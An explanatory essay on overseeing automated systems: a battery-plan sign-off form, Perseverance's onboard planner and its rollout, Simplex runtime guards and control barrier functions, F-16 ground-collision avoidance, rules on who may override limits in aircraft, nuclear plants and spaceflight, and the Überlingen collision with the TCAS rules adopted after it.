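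It matters for oversight whether the extra refusals were right, but the selection rates can't show this. The 61% rate reflects better review than the 83% rate if the physicians were noticing real weaknesses, but if they were only becoming more cautious, they may have turned down some better plans. The outcomes of cancer treatment would help settle the question, but they take years to appear. A rover team can instead plant a fault whose consequences it already knows, though reviewers in a simulation will probably behave differently from reviewers whose approval sends a plan to the rover.

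### A sign-off form for the battery plan

The form below applies these ideas to the 70-minute drive. The entries are invented, and so is the team's rule that a plan must keep at least 20 Wh above the floor. The reviewer completes the first two rows before the software displays the plan.

| Stage | What the form asks for | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the plan | Own estimate of the lowest charge | 525 Wh |
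| Before seeing the plan | Worst ground on the map | Smooth patch near the end of the drive, possibly sand |
| See | Lowest predicted charge and the floor | 425 Wh at minute 130; floor 400 Wh |
| See | What would use up the margin | Drive power of 171 W, or a starting charge of 675 Wh |
| See | Next tightest limit | Photographs end ten minutes before the orbiter passes |
| See | All changes since the last version | Drive 20 minutes shorter; photographs 20 minutes earlier and from further away |
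| See | Best rejected alternative, and why | 80-minute drive; no margin on battery or time |
| Confirm | Battery floor, from the flight rules | 400 Wh |
| Confirm | Starting charge, from the latest telemetry | 698 Wh; the plan assumes 700 Wh |
| Confirm | Highest power on recent drives, from telemetry | 165 W; the plan assumes 150 W |
| Confirm | Lowest charge, recalculated with the measured values | 698 − 100 − 192.5 = 405.5 Wh |
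| Record | Reason for any large difference from the first estimate | The estimate left out 100 Wh for preheating |
| Record | What the reviewer could not check | The last 15 metres, which no ground-level photograph covers |
| Record | Decision, reason, plan version, name and time | Returned: the margin may be only 5.5 Wh |

The constraint checker correctly passed this plan because its predicted margin was 25 Wh. The reviewer returned it because recent drives had sometimes used more power than the plan assumed. A 60-minute drive at 165 W would leave 433 Wh, which satisfies the team's rule even with the less favourable figures. The planner can make that change quickly, but the reviewer should then check the whole list of changes again, because an approval applies to only one version.

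The reviewer must copy the floor, the starting charge and the power from sources other than the planner's file. If all three came from that file, the recalculation would test only the planner's arithmetic. The form also asks for numbers and places instead of ticked boxes, because a tired reviewer can tick "battery checked" without looking at the battery.

Reviewers can still fill in a form like this mechanically, for instance by copying the plan's 150 W into the row for measured power. The team can check for this by occasionally planting a plan with an outdated power figure. If reviewers keep missing the error, the software could hide the planner's value until they have entered one from telemetry.

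## Limits approved in advance and enforced during execution

Perseverance's onboard planner, which has scheduled the rover's activities since October 2023, makes a new schedule about 16 times a sol, so reviewers on Earth cannot approve each one. Instead, the team approves limits beforehand, and the planner may change the schedule within them.

Rabideau and Benowitz explain in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (2017) that contact with Mars is too slow and infrequent for the rover to ask about each change, and that the length of many activities is hard to predict.

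Other machines must act too quickly for a person to approve each decision. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. There can also be too many possible plans for a person to read. If ten activities can each finish early, on time or late, a day can unfold in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different ways.

Reviewers who approve limits in advance should look for the worst schedule the limits permit, as well as reading the most likely one. Suppose a rover may photograph an outcrop at any time from 11:00 to 15:00, and may drive away at any time from 12:00 to 16:00. Its team expects it to take the photographs at 11:00 and drive away at 13:00, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with that schedule. But if a cold morning delays the camera until after noon, the limits allow the rover to drive first and then photograph empty ground. The team needs to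 add a rule that the drive can't start until the photographs are finished.

### The Simplex architecture

Limits protect a machine only if something enforces them, which is the job of a runtime guard. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a standard design for one, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

- **An untrusted controller** runs the machine most of the time. It may perform very well, but it is too complex for engineers to verify fully.
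- **A trusted fallback** is a simpler controller that engineers have verified. It keeps the machine safe, though it may accomplish little else.
- **A switching rule** gives control to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the machine within its limits.

One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a fallback based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers using this design have to prove much more about the fallback and the switching rule than about the main controller, so a neural network or a language model could serve as the main controller.

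The switch has to happen well before the machine reaches a hard constraint. Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards a wall at 10 m/s, and a brake command has no effect for 0.5 seconds, during which the vehicle covers 5 metres. If the brakes then slow it at 5 m/s², it needs another 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The guard must therefore trigger braking while the wall is at least 15 metres away.

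On gravel, the brakes may slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s². Braking then takes 12.5 metres and the whole stop takes 17.5 metres. A guard set to act at 15 metres acts 2.5 metres too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The guard's code works as intended, but the engineers gave it the wrong figure for grip.

Fifteen metres is too short even on a good surface. If the guard measures the distance ten times a second, the vehicle can travel a metre between measurements. The untrusted controller might also be accelerating the vehicle when the guard intervenes, and accelerating at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay would raise the stopping distance from 15 metres to about 17.4. The guard has to allow for the worst command the controller could give during the delay, because the design is meant to remove the need to trust that controller.

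Engineers could set the guard to assume gravel everywhere, but it would then interrupt safe approaches on dry ground. In a cramped yard, the vehicle might never reach its loading bay. Measuring the grip while driving would allow a smaller margin, but the guard would then depend on another sensor.

The guard must also be separate from the software it monitors. If the main controller can overwrite the guard's memory, use up its processor time or supply its only estimate of distance, one fault can make both the controller and the guard fail (a common-cause failure). Hitomi's Sun-angle check failed this way because it used the same wrong estimate of the satellite's orientation as the software turning the satellite.

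A good fallback isn't always available. A rover can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft can't, and some chemical reactors keep heating up after their feed stops. Engineers also have to decide when the main controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the wall is slightly more than 15 metres away, control may switch back and forth, so they normally require some extra distance first.

### Control barrier functions

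A Simplex guard does nothing until it takes over completely. A control barrier function allows smaller, earlier corrections. Engineers define a quantity h that is zero or more whenever the machine is safe, then permit only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that they choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h gets close to zero, the rate at which it may fall also gets close to zero. As long as the machine always has some command that satisfies the condition, h can't become negative.

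For the vehicle, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. Ignoring the half-second delay, and with α set to 0.5 per second, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would face these limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | Accelerate by up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | Hold its speed, but not accelerate |
| 20 m | 10 m | Brake by at least 2.5 m/s² |
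| 10 m | 0 m | Brake by the full 5 m/s² |

The software usually picks the permitted command closest to the controller's. If the controller commands braking of 1 m/s² at 20 metres, the software increases it to 2.5 m/s², but it leaves a command of 3 m/s² unchanged.

Braking early also leaves some grip in reserve. If the restriction first takes effect 30 metres from the wall, the vehicle never has to brake harder than about 2.5 m/s², so it would stop in time even on the gravel. But the software interferes with the controller at distances where a Simplex guard would not. A larger α delays the correction but makes it harsher.

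The guarantee still depends on the engineers' figures. If the vehicle came round a corner at 10 m/s and found the wall 11 metres away, h would be 1 metre, which counts as safe, but on gravel the vehicle would need 12.5 metres to stop. Finding a suitable h is also much harder for a rover that could slip, tip over or run out of charge than for a vehicle facing a single wall.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

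The US Air Force began using an automatic ground collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. It is meant for cases where a working aircraft is about to hit the ground because its pilot has passed out, become disoriented or looked away for too long. In this system, the pilot has the role of the untrusted controller.

The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path would pass too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

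The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until the last moment, later than an alert pilot would normally pull up. In the 30-degree dive above, acting a second earlier would add 100 metres of clearance but interrupt more deliberate manoeuvres. Waiting this long makes the system sensitive to errors in the map, the aircraft's position and its expected performance, just as the vehicle's guard was sensitive to gravel.

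Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick. This is management by exception, with the veto still available after the automation has started to act. A pilot who has passed out cannot use the veto, so the aircraft pulls up, which is the right default here. (Whether a person should always have the last word is disputed.)

By the early 2020s, public counts credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona in 2016. Cases like this are unusually good evidence that a safeguard works, because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without it. Some of the other pilots might have recovered without help. The counts also leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and any times it acted unnecessarily.

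### How Perseverance reschedules its own day

The F-16's system enforces a single limit for a few seconds at a time, while Perseverance's planner must satisfy many limits for a sol or more and also chooses what the rover does next.

Before October 2023, Perseverance followed a master sequence like Curiosity's, which gave every activity a fixed time and some spare minutes. If the rover finished taking photographs early, it waited for the next activity's start time. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a finding from the study of Curiosity's science campaigns that activities took, on average, 28% less time than predicted.

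The team now sends a plan file that lists each activity's priority, its window of permitted start times and any dependencies on other activities. The file also sets limits for the whole plan: a maximum power draw, a minimum battery charge and the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over. The planner decides when each activity runs, when the rover sleeps and when the heaters come on. It does not control the commands within an activity, which people still write and check.

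A dependency can require that an earlier activity succeeded, that it finished whether or not it succeeded, or that it either finished or was never scheduled. Suppose a rover is due to drive, take photographs and then make a weather measurement, but the drive runs long and leaves no time for the photographs. The rover loses the measurement too if it depends on the photographs having finished, but can still make it if the dependency also allows for photographs that were never scheduled. Parjan and Gaines's tests covered both versions. The looser one keeps a single problem from cancelling the rest of the sol's activities, but it would be dangerous for some other activities. For example, a drive that depends on the arm being stowed should require that the stowing succeeded.

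Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, describes how the software builds a schedule:

1. Take the activity with the highest priority that it has not yet considered.
2. Start with the permitted window and remove every time that would break a dependency or exceed a resource such as power or battery charge.
3. Place the activity at one of the remaining times, with the heating it needs. If no time remains, leave the activity out.
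4. Go on to the next activity without reconsidering the earlier ones.

The planner never goes back to step 1 for an activity it has already placed, so it can miss a schedule that would work. Computer scientists call this search without backtracking. Suppose two half-hour activities both need the camera mast. The more important one can start at any time from 12:00 to 14:00, but the other can start only at 12:00. The planner will probably put the first at 12:00 and drop the second, although starting the first at 12:30 would make room for both. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) taught users to expect about nine in ten activities to start as early as their windows allowed, even if this wasted energy.

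The planner is therefore incomplete, but whatever it schedules should still satisfy the limits in its model. The team accepted this weakness because the rover's processor runs at only 133 MHz and handles about 90 software tasks. Without backtracking, an average scheduling cycle takes six seconds. People may also find the schedules easier to predict, since the planner always places activities in order of priority.

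### When the planner makes a new schedule

The planner reschedules in response to events. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, list the triggers:

- a new plan begins
- the rover wakes up
- an activity ends much earlier or later than expected
- an activity fails, or the software stops or cancels it
- a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake

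Between these events, another program checks the rover about once a second and makes small adjustments. If the photographs finish 20 minutes early, it can start the drive early, as long as the motors are warm and the drive's window has opened. It can also delay an activity whose heater is running late. If the delay grows too long, the program cancels the activity, which triggers a new schedule. The software also limits how often the planner can run, so that it doesn't take too much processor time. In flight, the number of scheduling cycles per sol has ranged from 5 to 55.

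Beneath the planner are other protections, which according to Gaines are the same ones that guard against mistakes in human commands. They check whether activities conflict, and monitor the rover's power draw, battery charge and temperatures. The planner can't move the periods reserved for communication, and its requests for the rover to sleep go through the same checks as requests from Earth. On long drives, the team doesn't let the charge fall below 40%, and the drive's own commands can also end the drive early if the battery gets too low.

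This arrangement resembles Simplex in that simpler mechanisms can stop a complex planner. But the two may not be fully separate. The planner gets the battery's charge from an onboard estimator, and a monitor that used the same estimate could miss an error in it.

### A release in stages

The team gave the planner more authority in steps, which Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, calls "crawl, walk, run".

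| Stage | Date | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
| First trial on Mars | May–July 2023 | About 30 minutes of dummy activities that moved no hardware |
| Second trial | May–July 2023 | Dummy activities, plus sleep, heating and communication periods |
| Third trial | May–July 2023 | A whole sol of real activities |
| First release | 5 October 2023 | Start times, with the order of activities fixed |
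| Second release | Complete by May 2024 | The order as well, plus longer drives and optional activities |

Before the trials, engineers tested the planner mostly in simulation and later on a nearly identical rover on Earth. Parjan and Gaines report that testing for the first release exposed 57 anomalies. The team fixed the software or adopted a workaround for each, such as a new flight rule. By then Perseverance had been on Mars for about 500 sols, so the engineers could adapt plans the rover had already carried out, and they dropped a formal programme of randomised tests. Real plans are better evidence about ordinary sols, but randomised tests would have covered more of the rare combinations in which a flexible schedule might go wrong.

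Each stage also taught people how the planner behaved. More than 150 staff took a seven-session course, and a specialist in the planner sat in on the daily work for about six months. In August 2023 the team rehearsed full planning shifts on what would otherwise have been days off.

The team also decided in advance what would make it return to the old method. It would reconsider if several one-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours to prepare, or if a fault in the simulator left commands inadequately checked. Heating worried the team most, and under Hazelrig and colleagues' criteria, almost any odd thermal behaviour would probably be enough. These criteria work like flight rules for the automation, so people at the end of a ten-hour shift didn't have to decide from scratch how much trouble justified going back to the old method.

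The team did not use some of the planner's features on Mars. The software can represent a preferred time for an activity, which MAPGEN's users had wanted 20 years earlier, but the team left this switched off because the benefit did not justify the testing it would need. This was probably sensible, since each added freedom lets the planner produce more schedules that nobody has examined.

### The record so far

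Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, updates the figures that Waldram gave eight months earlier.

| Since October 2023 | To 29 January 2025 | To 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans carried out | 257 | 384 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 |
| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 |
| Activities requested by people and carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km |

By January 2025, staff had filed 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission over the same period. Most described problems that people on the ground caught. None led the team to abandon the planner, though the rover has gone back to the old method for other reasons, such as a software update and the weeks when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. The team also needs the old method to plan while the rover is in safe mode, so people have to stay skilled in using it.

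The rover now gets more done. In the first year, the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving, including 75 metres on one drive. The team can also mark activities as optional, to run only if there is enough time and energy. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of these optional activities ran, which added about 7.7% to the rover's activities. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, October 2026) reports that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly since the change. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026), citing a new paper, reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%.

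Most of these figures come from the people who built or run the planner, but there are enough plans to show that it works on ordinary sols. The figures are weaker evidence about disasters. If each plan had the same independent chance of destroying the rover, 384 plans without a loss would be compatible with a chance as high as 0.8% (at 95% confidence). The real risk is probably much lower, because a destructive plan would also have to get past the other protections, but the flight record alone can't establish that.

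### Problems with heat and power

Six of the 25 reports involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes 3.5 of these to how the team had described heating, 1.5 to the planner's flight software and one to a process on the ground. The halves apparently reflect a failure with more than one cause. In one of the software cases, the team started a plan in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter, and the rover rejected the whole file.

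Heating is hard to plan because motors and instruments have to be warm before use, and warming them takes longer in the cold morning. The planner looks up the heating time in tables that engineers prepare on Earth. When Waldram described the process, the scripts for making these tables were new and people still had to review the output by hand, which made mistakes possible.

The rover can miss an activity even when the table is correct. Suppose some photographs must start between 10:00 and 10:10, and the camera's heater should need 40 minutes. The planner starts the heater at 9:20. The morning is colder than expected and the heater needs 55 minutes, so the camera is ready at 10:15 and the planner cancels the photographs. The limits protected the camera, but the scientists lost their photographs because the window was too narrow for the uncertainty in the heating time.

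If a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility in its timing, the planning software now adds a dummy activity 20 minutes before it. In the example, the rover would wake and start heating at 9:00, which should leave enough time even on the cold morning. This uses extra energy even on mornings when the heater would have been ready anyway.

Other workarounds were harder for operators to see. Hazelrig and colleagues report that limitations in the rover's hardware and older software forced the team to reduce some thermal margins, occasionally to less than zero. The planning tools did not display these reductions, so the rover sometimes seemed to disobey the laws of physics. Reviewers can't object to reductions that their tools don't show.

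The planner's model also left out some limits. For instance, a heater on the sample-handling arm puts extra mechanical load on the arm each time it is switched on or off. Operators have to force the rover to stay awake through several activities because the planner would otherwise let it nap between them to save energy.

The power problems came from disagreement between models. As of March 2025, the mission was using three power models and had not reconciled them. The ground model usually predicted a lower battery charge than the rover had. Underestimating the charge is safer than overestimating it, but it led people to leave out activities that would have fitted.

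Operators found that they could fit an activity into a plan that would otherwise seem to use too much energy by marking it as optional, because the ground model doesn't count the energy for optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues list this workaround under the heading "Lie". It is a reasonable use of the planner, because the rover checks its real charge before adding the activity. However, the energy check on Earth no longer covers everything the rover may do, so the battery's protection depends more on the minimum charge in the plan file and on the rover's estimate of its charge. Errors in either are therefore more serious.

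A limit can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. To avoid charging the battery past its maximum, the planner kept the rover's computer awake to use up energy. This drained the battery further than getting rid of the surplus through resistors would have. The planner had stayed within its limit, and people had to look at the telemetry to see that it was wasting energy.

### What people still oversee

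People check the limits before they send a plan, but they no longer see exactly what the rover will do. The team first intended to simulate many possible versions of each sol and remove the bad ones. It now simulates only the most likely version and relies on the limits and the rover's other protections to handle the others. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is enough because the limits leave the planner few real choices. For example, the cameras work mostly in daylight, and several instruments can't operate at the same time. This argument weakens each time the team lets the planner reorder more activities, so each such change should be a reason to simulate more versions again.

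If earlier activities finish ahead of time, the rover may start driving sooner and go tens of metres further than the simulation predicted. Reviewers should therefore examine the ground as far as the limits would let the rover go. Otherwise, the rover could drive onto sand that nobody has looked at, even though people approved the drive beforehand, as they did with the routes that Claude planned.

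Many rules also remain outside the plan file. Hazelrig and colleagues report that around the time of landing, software could check about 60 of the mission's roughly 800 flight rules, and people had to check most of the others. The onboard planner can't detect when a sequence inside an activity breaks one of these rules.

The limits need revision when the rover ages or reaches new terrain, as Perseverance's tilt limit did. The power supply is also weakening, so a minimum battery charge that rarely affects the schedule today may force cancellations in a few years. An operator under pressure to restore the cancelled activities will be tempted to lower the minimum, though planning fewer activities might be better.

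After each sol, people compare what ran with what they expected. The rover sends back a summary of its schedules, including the status of each activity, and software turns this into a record that the team can open in its usual planning tool. For a rover like the one in the earlier examples, part of the comparison might look like this:

| Expected | What happened | What the team should ask |
|---|---|---|
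| Drive from 13:00 to 14:30 | Drive from 12:40 to 14:30 | Had anyone reviewed the last stretch of ground? |
| Heater ready after 40 minutes | Ready after 55 minutes | Should the heating table change before this cancels an activity? |
| Lowest charge of 425 Wh | Lowest charge of 460 Wh | Is the power model too cautious, or was the sol unusually warm? |
| Optional photographs of clouds | Not scheduled | Was there too little energy, or did the planner place something else first? |

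To find out why the planner dropped an activity, engineers can use a tool that reruns the planner's code from the conditions the rover recorded and displays each step. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code or its tables. If a table gives 40 minutes for a heater that needs 55, the rerun will also use 40, and only the measured temperatures will reveal the error.

One sol of data rarely justifies changing a model. Suppose that over 30 sols the lowest charge is 35 Wh higher than predicted on average, with a standard deviation of 15 Wh. The average error is then known to within about 5 Wh, so the team could reasonably raise its predictions by 30 Wh. It should not also reduce the margin by 30 Wh, because the sols still vary and the margin has to cover the worst of them. If the measured charge then fell below the new prediction for several sols in a row, the team should lower the predictions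 again before adding more activities.

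## Who may override a limit, and what the law requires

A planner can't lower a rover's minimum battery charge to fit in another activity, but a person with enough authority can. If people can always override a limit, they will sometimes do so by mistake, but if nobody can, keeping to the limit will sometimes cause an accident.

Suppose a machine approaches a limit 1,000 times, crossing it would be safer in five of those cases, and every wrong choice causes an accident. If nobody can override the limit, there are five accidents. If people can override it, and they cross it in four of those five cases but also in 1% of the other 995, there are about 11 accidents, one from the missed crossing and about ten from the wrong ones. The override reduces accidents only if people wrongly cross the limit in fewer than about 0.4% of the 995 cases. Few organisations know how often their limits are wrong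 or how often their staff would be, so reasonable engineers can disagree about whether to allow an override.

### Rules and physical limits

Suppose a rover's computer shuts down if the battery holds less than 300 Wh, and engineers have set a minimum of 400 Wh to keep a margin above that physical limit. A manager can waive the minimum and approve a plan that takes the charge down to 385 Wh, but no approval can keep the computer running at 250 Wh. The 300 Wh figure is itself the engineers' estimate, so anyone who uses part of the margin is relying on that estimate.

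Aircraft have both kinds of limit. Large airliners must normally withstand 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g) in service, and certification rules require their structure to survive 1.5 times that load, or 3.75 g, for a few seconds. A pilot who pulls 3 g violates the service limit, but the wing probably won't break. A stall, by contrast, is a physical limit because the wing loses lift beyond a certain angle to the airflow, and pulling harder makes the stall worse.

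### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus has used computers to enforce such limits since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, pulling the sidestick fully back gives the steepest climb the computers permit, and the pilot can't stall the aircraft, exceed 2.5 g or bank beyond 67 degrees. On Boeing's 777, the control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can bank further.

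The argument for Airbus's design is that a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside has no time to judge how hard to pull. Enforced limits let the pilot pull all the way back at once. Otherwise, a cautious pilot may pull too gently and hit the hill, and a frightened one may pull too hard and stall. Permission to exceed 2.5 g often would not help, because the aircraft would stall first. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft at 1.3 times its stalling speed can produce only about 1.7 g before it stalls.

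The argument for letting pilots override limits, as Boeing does, is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific after its crew lost control. The recovery put roughly 5 g on the aircraft, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. A system that held the aircraft to 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery. Defenders of Airbus's stricter limits can reply that a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

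Enforced limits also depend on sensors. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 supplied false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow, and the computers twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, at first without effect. Airbus's computers drop some protections when they detect unreliable data, which can leave pilots without protection at a difficult moment. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, another A330. The computers dropped the stall protection, a pilot held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

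Neither an enforced limit nor one the pilot can override is clearly safer in every situation. Enforcement makes most sense where crossing the limit almost never helps, as with a stall, and where independent sensors can detect a false reading. The case for an override is stronger where the limit includes a deliberate margin and staying within it means certain destruction. The F-16's ground-avoidance system combines the two approaches. It acts without the pilot's permission, but a conscious pilot can interrupt it.

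### Emergency departures at nuclear plants

US nuclear regulations allow an override but restrict who may use it and when. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the operator runs the plant. Under section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the federal code, the operator may depart from them if all of these are true:

- there is an emergency
- the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety
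- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent

Section 50.54(y) adds that a licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. This is the lowest rank that may approve it, according to *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plant must also notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

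In the example of the 1,000 approaches, suppose a senior operator blocked nine of the ten wrong overrides and one of the four right ones. One accident would come from a wrong override and two from limits that people should have crossed. The total would be three accidents, compared with 11 with a free override and five with none. This works only if the approver is available in time and can tell right overrides from wrong ones. The regulation gives the decision to someone at the plant because waiting for a regulator in Washington could take too long.

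A plant that only wants to avoid an unnecessary shutdown has to ask the regulator. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors* describes cases in which obeying a specification would force a power reduction or shutdown with no corresponding safety benefit. In those cases, the NRC may decide not to enforce the limit. Keeping this route separate from the one for emergencies makes it harder to present a commercial inconvenience as an emergency.

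The newer Part 53 regulations for reactors in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, keep the same emergency test. They also let a "generally licensed reactor operator" give the approval, which is a different kind of licence, but a licensed person must still approve.

### Waiving a flight rule

Spaceflight teams usually have more time to decide. During Space Shuttle flights, the flight director could depart from a rule immediately to protect the crew, while a management team considered less urgent waivers. On a robotic mission, the engineers who want an exception typically write down their reasons, specialists in the affected system assess the risk, and a manager with authority over the rule accepts or refuses. The required signatures vary between missions.

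Suppose the rover with the 400 Wh minimum is parked in the shade of a ridge. Its lowest charge was 445 Wh this sol and will fall by 60 Wh every sol, so it will be down to 265 Wh in three sols. A drive into sunlight would take the charge to 370 Wh once, after which the solar panels could recharge the battery. Both choices break the rule, but only staying put leads to a shutdown. The waiver could read as follows:

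| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Charge must not fall below 400 Wh |
| Departure | Limit lowered to 350 Wh for one drive |
| Reason | In the shade, the charge would fall to 265 Wh within three sols |
| Evidence | Predicted low of 370 Wh, using power readings from the last ten sols |
| Conditions | No photographs before the drive; the onboard guard enforces 350 Wh |
| Approved by | Mission manager, on the power engineer's advice |
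| Expires | When the charge returns to 400 Wh, or after two sols |
| Follow-up | Compare the lowest measured charge with 370 Wh |

The waiver replaces one limit with another, so the rover still has a runtime guard during the drive. The expiry date matters because people can easily treat a successful exception as evidence that the rule was too strict. If the rover gets through at 370 Wh, the team learns that its prediction was good for one drive, but it learns very little about whether 350 Wh would be safe every week.

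A written record of a waiver is a weak safeguard if the people who could object never read it. NASA's experience before the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a well-known example. After hot gas damaged the rubber seals in a booster joint on an earlier flight, managers placed a formal constraint on further launches. The booster project's manager then waived it for every flight that followed, including *Challenger*'s last. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that no system required all levels of management to consider such waivers.

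### Two instructions over Überlingen

An override can also fail when two authorities give opposite instructions and the operators haven't agreed which one prevails. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. The account below follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigators.

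Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses signals from other aircraft's transponders. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its crew was told to descend.

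The controller responsible, in Zurich, was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies and was preoccupied with a delayed Airbus heading for a nearby airport. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. Their work had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own system and tried to telephone Zurich, but couldn't get through.

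| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS issues a climb instruction to the Tupolev, whose crew is starting to descend, and a descend instruction to the Boeing |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb instruction; the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
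| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, then gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. They would probably have survived if only the controller or only TCAS had directed the aircraft. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't sent the Boeing down too. If both crews had followed TCAS, each moving away from the other vertically at 1,500 feet per minute for the last 25 seconds, the aircraft would have ended up about 1,250 feet apart. TCAS could reverse its instructions only after the aircraft had swapped altitudes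 by more than 100 feet, which never happened because both were descending together.

The Tupolev crew's mistake is easy to understand. The controller had spoken first, mentioned the other traffic and then repeated himself. He did not know about the advisories, because TCAS had no automatic link to the ground. The crew could not know which advisory the Boeing had received, but the system's design made it very likely to be the opposite of theirs. The copilot who noticed the contradiction was sitting behind the pilots and had no official role on the flight.

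One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but another described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision. Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, told pilots that nothing should prevent them from using their best judgement. The investigators thought this gave pilots a freedom that was incompatible with TCAS, which coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft.

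### Making the collision-avoidance system the final authority

The danger was known before the collision. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that also involved a conflicting instruction from a controller and a crew that manoeuvred against an advisory. ("ACAS" is the international name for systems of this kind.) According to ICAO (2002), pilots were already supposed to follow the advisory in such a conflict, under training objectives issued in 1997. When the aircraft collided, staff at EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, were preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which covered incidents in which crews had responded badly.

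ICAO then moved the instruction from training material into its operating procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation (2004) reported that the November 2003 amendment required crews to comply with an advisory even if a controller contradicted it. The current European wording, reproduced in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory immediately and never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the rule also bars the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

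Pilots may refuse an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO (2003) ranks stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings above collision avoidance, because a crew shouldn't fly into the ground to avoid another aircraft. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command also remains responsible for taking the action that will best avert a collision.

This arrangement gives the machine priority over the controller but not control of the aircraft, so it depends on pilots following the machine's instructions. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured how often pilots comply, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe's airspace.

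| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% |

The eight-second figures are probably too harsh. The standard assumption is that a pilot takes five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate, so some responses that counted as opposite after eight seconds may only have been late. But extra time doesn't explain everything, since pilots correctly followed only 22% of climb advisories after eight seconds and 21% of those that lasted at least 12 seconds. The study did not investigate why, and FlightGlobal reports that EUROCONTROL did not consider the study well suited to judging the direct effect on safety.

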